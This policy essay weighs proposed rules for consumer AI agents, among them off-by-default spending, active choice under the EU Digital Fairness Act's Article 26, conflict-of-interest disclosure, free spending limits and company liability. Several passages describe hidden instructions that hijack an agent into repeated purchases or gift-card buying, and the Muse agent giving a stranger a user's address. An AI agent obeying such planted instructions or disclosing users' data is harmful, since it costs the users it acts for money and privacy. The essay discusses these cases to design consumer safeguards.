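To compare the effects of these rules, imagine an agent that costs $20 a month. It reads its user's email, writes to people and pays with a saved card. All of these features are on by default, and the agent asks for approval only when its reviewing software flags a possible problem. The company trains on users' conversations, earns commission from some shops, and offers a spending limit only on a more expensive plan. One new customer, Tom, presses the largest button on every screen and never opens a menu.

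| Rule | What changes on day one | What Tom ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions off until chosen | The agent can read but not send or spend | Each ability, once a task needs it |
| Business protections for personal accounts | Training off, while sending may stay on | No training, unless a screen asks him for it |
| Active choice at first use | No purchases until the user picks a level | Probably the level the screen makes easiest |
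| Refusing as easy as accepting | Equal buttons wherever the agent asks | Perhaps no training, but purchases allowed |
| Choices survive updates | Nothing | Whatever he clicked at the start |
| Protective controls free on every plan | A spending limit is available | No limit, because he never sets one |
| Published figures on changed settings | Nothing | Nothing directly |
| Company pays for harm under a preset | Probably tighter presets, at the company's choice | Compensation, unless one of his clicks counts as a choice |

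### Risky actions off until chosen

A rule that sending and spending must start switched off does almost nothing for a user who presses Allow the first time the agent needs permission to buy a train ticket. The rule mostly protects people who never need these abilities. Suppose 1,000 people sign up and only 400 ever ask the agent to send a message. Even if all 400 approve without reading, the other 600 have an agent that cannot email their files to a thief. If sending were on from the start, the agent could do that on all 1,000 accounts.

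Safe defaults make products less useful. The Commission rejected switching off addictive features for everyone partly because it worried about business models and consumers' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. Among people who responded to its consultation and supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent preferred to opt in to such features. Because this figure covers only people who already supported EU action, it doesn't measure public opinion.

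The worry that safe defaults make products worse for consumers is stronger for agents than for social media. With autoplay off, a viewer only has to tap to see the next video, but an agent with spending turned off can't make the booking it was bought to make. The company can instead ask for permission when the task needs it, so the user only has to answer one question. Some people would still never learn that their agent can send messages, a feature they might have liked. The worry about business models is weaker, because if a company earns less when people decline a feature, part of its earlier income came from people who didn't want it.

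The rule must also define which actions are risky. If lawmakers listed only purchases, an agent could still give a stranger its user's address, as Muse did with Matt Robb's. If they listed everything that might go wrong, Tom would get so many requests that he would start approving them unread within his first week. A short list of permissions would probably work better than either, provided the company had to request each one separately. If it could request them all with one "Get started" button, the rule would change a screen but not what the agent is allowed to do.

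Paternalism is a weak objection to a setting that an adult can change with one press, but a stronger one to a rule that nobody can waive. Zimmeck notes that the legal scholar Daniel Solove has argued for substantive privacy rights that people cannot sign away, in place of notices and choices. A fixed limit on what an agent may spend would apply the same idea, and it would protect Tom better than any preset. But it would also restrict someone who can barely use their hands and bought an agent to avoid pressing buttons.

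People annoyed by any of these rules can switch to a product with weaker safeguards. The Digital Fairness Act reduces this risk by applying to every trader that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based, so switching to an American agent would not avoid the rules. People could still run free software at home with a downloadable model, and there may then be no trader to fine. Asking users one question for each ability probably wouldn't lead many of them to do that, though a prompt for every message might.

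### Business protections for personal accounts

A rule giving personal accounts the same defaults as business accounts would end the two-tiered system that King and colleagues criticise. Compliance would be easy to check because the company has already written the business version. In the example, the company would stop training on Tom's conversations unless he agreed.

This rule works less well for agent features, because organisations' presets vary so much. With ChatGPT, for instance, lawmakers would have to choose between the Business and Enterprise presets. If they chose Business, OpenAI could weaken that preset, leaving a two-person firm worse off without protecting Tom any better. Enterprise is the safer choice because its customers are better able to object to such a change. But some Enterprise features turn on after two weeks unless an administrator refuses, and Tom has no administrator.

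Even the training part would change European practice. All the developers in the study that mentioned the GDPR relied on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require the user's consent. That helps explain how Meta could launch Muse in the EU with training on by default.

### The choice at first use

Under Article 26, Tom would have to pick a level of autonomy before his agent bought anything. If he closed the window without answering, the agent would presumably have no authority to buy, which is the safe outcome. But Tom would answer, and the screen might put "Let my agent handle it" in large type above two longer sentences about confirming contracts. He would press the large type.

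The Act would limit that design through a general ban on manipulative interfaces and a list of ten forbidden techniques, including making the highlighted option look like the only one. It would be harder to prove that the order of three honest sentences is manipulative. A regulator could compare versions, as researchers have done with cookie banners. If far more people pick full autonomy when it comes first than when it comes last, the order is affecting their choices.

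People would also choose on the first day, when they know least about the agent. A sensible user might want it to ask about everything for a month and then ask less often. The Act allows later changes, but most people would have no reason to revisit the setting. Dolejš mentions that a consumer could put a time limit on the choice. A stricter rule could make full autonomy expire after, say, three months, so that the company had to ask again. That would add an occasional prompt.

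A maximum price for each contract doesn't limit the total a consumer can lose. Suppose Tom's sister lets the agent buy anything under €50 without asking. A thief who takes control of the agent through hidden instructions could make 40 purchases of €49 and spend €1,960. A monthly spending limit would cap the total loss. The Act lets consumers set their own conditions, but an ordinary user would probably think first of limiting the price of each purchase.

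This rule covers messages only if they conclude a contract. If Robb had chosen to confirm every contract, and if the final text covers sales as well as purchases, Muse might have had to ask him before accepting the offer for his keyboard. Muse would not have had to ask before sending his address. Article 26 also excludes financial services, where an agent can lose the most money in one step.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, left two questions for later study: whether the Act protects consumers well enough from AI agents, and whether it is neutral between technologies. Writing the three levels ("every", "some" and "none") into law could lock in one design. Companies may soon offer agents that learn which purchases their users care about, and those don't fit neatly into any of the three. The Commission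 could update its list of forbidden techniques alone, but changing the levels would presumably require a new law. The Act's definition also covers simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, so a program that reorders coffee could need the same screen as Muse.

Busch responds that waiting is now the greater risk. In the CERRE paper, he argues that the EU's laws on online platforms came when a few companies already dominated and intervention had become costly. He cites estimates, which nobody can check yet, that agents could handle 10 to 20 percent of online shopping transactions by 2030. His argument for acting early is stronger for a rule that makes companies ask a question than for one that fixes how they must build an agent, because a bad question is easier to replace than a bad design requirement.

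The Act applies to companies of every size, and size affects only the penalties. If designing, translating and testing the screen costs €50,000, that is €5 per user for a company with 10,000 users and half a cent per user for one with ten million. The screen is still a small part of the cost of building an agent that people can trust with a payment card. Small firms that buy agents have a different complaint, because the Act protects consumers. A two-person company that signs up for ChatGPT Business would not get the choice that the same two people would get at home.

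### When the agent earns a commission

Under Article 26, if an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if the consumer chose full autonomy. Legal 500 calls this a duty of loyalty, meaning an agent's obligation to put the person it acts for first. Busch says the aim is to prevent AI agents from becoming double agents.

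In the example, suppose Tom makes ten purchases a month, six of them from shops that pay the company commission. He would see six prompts, each showing the price and the conflict of interest, and approve them all. The disclosure does little for him directly. But every prompt delays a sale, and the company loses some sales when a customer is asleep or changes their mind. It could avoid those losses by giving up the commission. Unlike most approval prompts, this one gives the company a reason to behave better even if no user reads it.

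The rule may also make free agents more tiresome to use than paid ones, because a company that charges users nothing needs another source of income. People who can't afford a subscription would then have to confirm more actions. A company might evade the duty by replacing commission with a yearly partnership fee, though the words "any conflict of interest" seem broad enough to cover the fee if regulators find out about it. The conflict is clearest for a shop's own assistant, which may have to ask about nearly everything because the shop earns money from the goods it sells.

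An adult who knows about the commission and doesn't mind would still have to confirm. That is somewhat paternalistic, but the rule addresses the company's motive more than the customer's judgement. Customers can't easily correct for the bias, because they don't see the offers the agent left out.

### Refusals that last

The Digital Fairness Act would ban designs that make refusing deliberately complicated or repeatedly press people to reverse a decision. BEUC cites a 2022 study for the Commission that found at least one manipulative design on 97 percent of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers.

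Making "No" as easy to press as "Yes" helps most when the user loses nothing by refusing. If a window asks to use someone's data to train AI, either button closes it equally quickly, so they may well press "No". But if an agent asks for approval to buy a train ticket they want, they have to press "Yes" to get it. Requiring equal buttons is therefore a good rule for data use but a weak one for agents' actions.

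The Act would also forbid companies to present a refusal as the wrong choice. King and colleagues argue that the name of OpenAI's training switch, "Improve the model for everyone", appeals to users' guilt about turning it off. A regulator might accept the name because the data may improve the model, but fewer users would probably consent if a company had to ask under a plainer name.

Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the Act's rules could become the new cookie banner. Domínguez de Olazábal fears the same about off switches. If companies overwhelm people with confusing controls, the frustration becomes an argument for weakening the law. A rule that a refusal lasts as long as a consent would mean fewer questions, because people could refuse once to let their data be used for training and not be asked again.

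A rule requiring safe defaults would also need to cover software updates, because an update could reset the defaults. Some ChatGPT users have reported finding the setting that allows training on their chats switched back on. Lawmakers could require a user's choices to persist through updates, changes of plan and new devices. The record that Article 26 requires would help, because consumers could compare the emailed copy with their current settings.

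A company could still rename the setting, or launch a new feature and argue that the old choice doesn't cover it. Suppose Tom's sister has told the agent to ask before every purchase, and the company then adds subscriptions. A good rule would apply her strictest relevant choice to the new feature. GitHub's reversal shows why such a rule is needed, because the company's new preset also covers features it hasn't yet released.

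The rule also needs an exception, or it would block improvements such as Google's switch to two-step verification. Updates should be allowed to tighten, but not loosen, a setting nobody has chosen, as long as users are told about the change and can undo it.

### Free controls and published figures

The imaginary company sells its spending limit only with the more expensive plan. If the law made protective controls free on every plan, Tom's sister could set a limit, though Tom still wouldn't. The rule would help careful people with little money, who now go without the protection. Combining it with a preset could also protect Tom, because a free limit of, say, $200 a month that is on from the start would cap his losses without requiring a decision from him until he reached it.

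Small developers could reasonably complain about the cost of some controls. A spending limit is cheap to run once built, but a searchable log of everything an agent does takes storage, and human support takes staff. The law could require the cheap controls from everyone and the log only from companies above a certain size. It would also have to define "protective control", since a company might otherwise call its limit a budgeting tool and keep charging for it.

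The lightest rule would require companies to publish figures on how people use safety settings, which would show whether the other rules work. A company already knows how many accounts have each setting, because its software has to read the setting before it acts. It could publish the share of users who made each preset stricter or looser, and the share of approval prompts that users refused. If 99 in 100 users approve every purchase within two seconds, the prompt isn't protecting them.

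Companies could report figures that make them look good, as Meta did with its 97 percent figure for Teen Accounts. A useful rule would therefore require them to report how many people were able to change a setting as well as how many did, and to separate people who chose a setting from those who never saw it. A company might respond by simplifying its settings until it had little to report, which might not be a bad result.

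### Paying for harm under a preset

Lawmakers could also let companies choose the default settings but make them pay for harm that occurs while a risky default is unchanged. If hidden instructions made a user's AI agent buy $800 of gift cards under its default settings, the company would refund the user. If the user had turned off a spending limit that was on by default, the user would bear the loss. Companies could change their defaults whenever the technology changed, so this rule is the least likely to lock in a particular design.

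The CERRE paper finds that existing EU rules leave it largely unclear how consumers, agent providers and sellers should share the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. In the United States, PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports Andrew Ferguson's view that businesses using agents cannot give up responsibility when something goes wrong. That view fits an airline with a chatbot better than it fits Tom, whose agent acts for him and whose contract makes him responsible for what it does.

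The FTC might also be able to act against a dangerous preset under existing law. Zimmeck explains that a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A company would argue that Tom could have avoided the loss by opening the menu. The research on defaults is a good reply, because it shows that companies can predict many people won't open it. The agency also has a strong remedy for misused data. King and colleagues report that it had made three companies delete both the personal information they had used to train AI systems and the resulting algorithms, though none was a large chatbot developer.

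In any dispute, it would be hard to prove what the user had authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. In PYMNTS's example, someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every decision within it. A log of accepted terms and the record of the user's chosen level would show whether the agent had stayed within its instructions. The user would need access to that log too, or the company would hold all the evidence.

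The obvious way to evade this rule is to present the preset as a choice. If Tom accepted an offer on the first day to "unlock your agent's full abilities", the company could argue that he had changed the setting himself. To prevent this, the law would have to count a setting as his choice only if he had picked it from equal options, separately from signing up, and could have used the agent without it. This rule would therefore work only alongside the rules on refusals and active choice.

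Losses from an attack on an agent can also come all at once. Suppose a small company has 100,000 customers paying $20 a month, which brings in $24 million a year. If a hidden instruction on a popular website reached 5 percent of those customers in one afternoon and cost each of them $3,000, the company would owe $15 million. It might close, leaving the victims with nothing. Compulsory insurance would cover the victims' losses, but the premiums would burden small firms most. A company could lower its premium by starting customers with a low spending limit. A $200 limit would reduce the losses in this example to $1 million.
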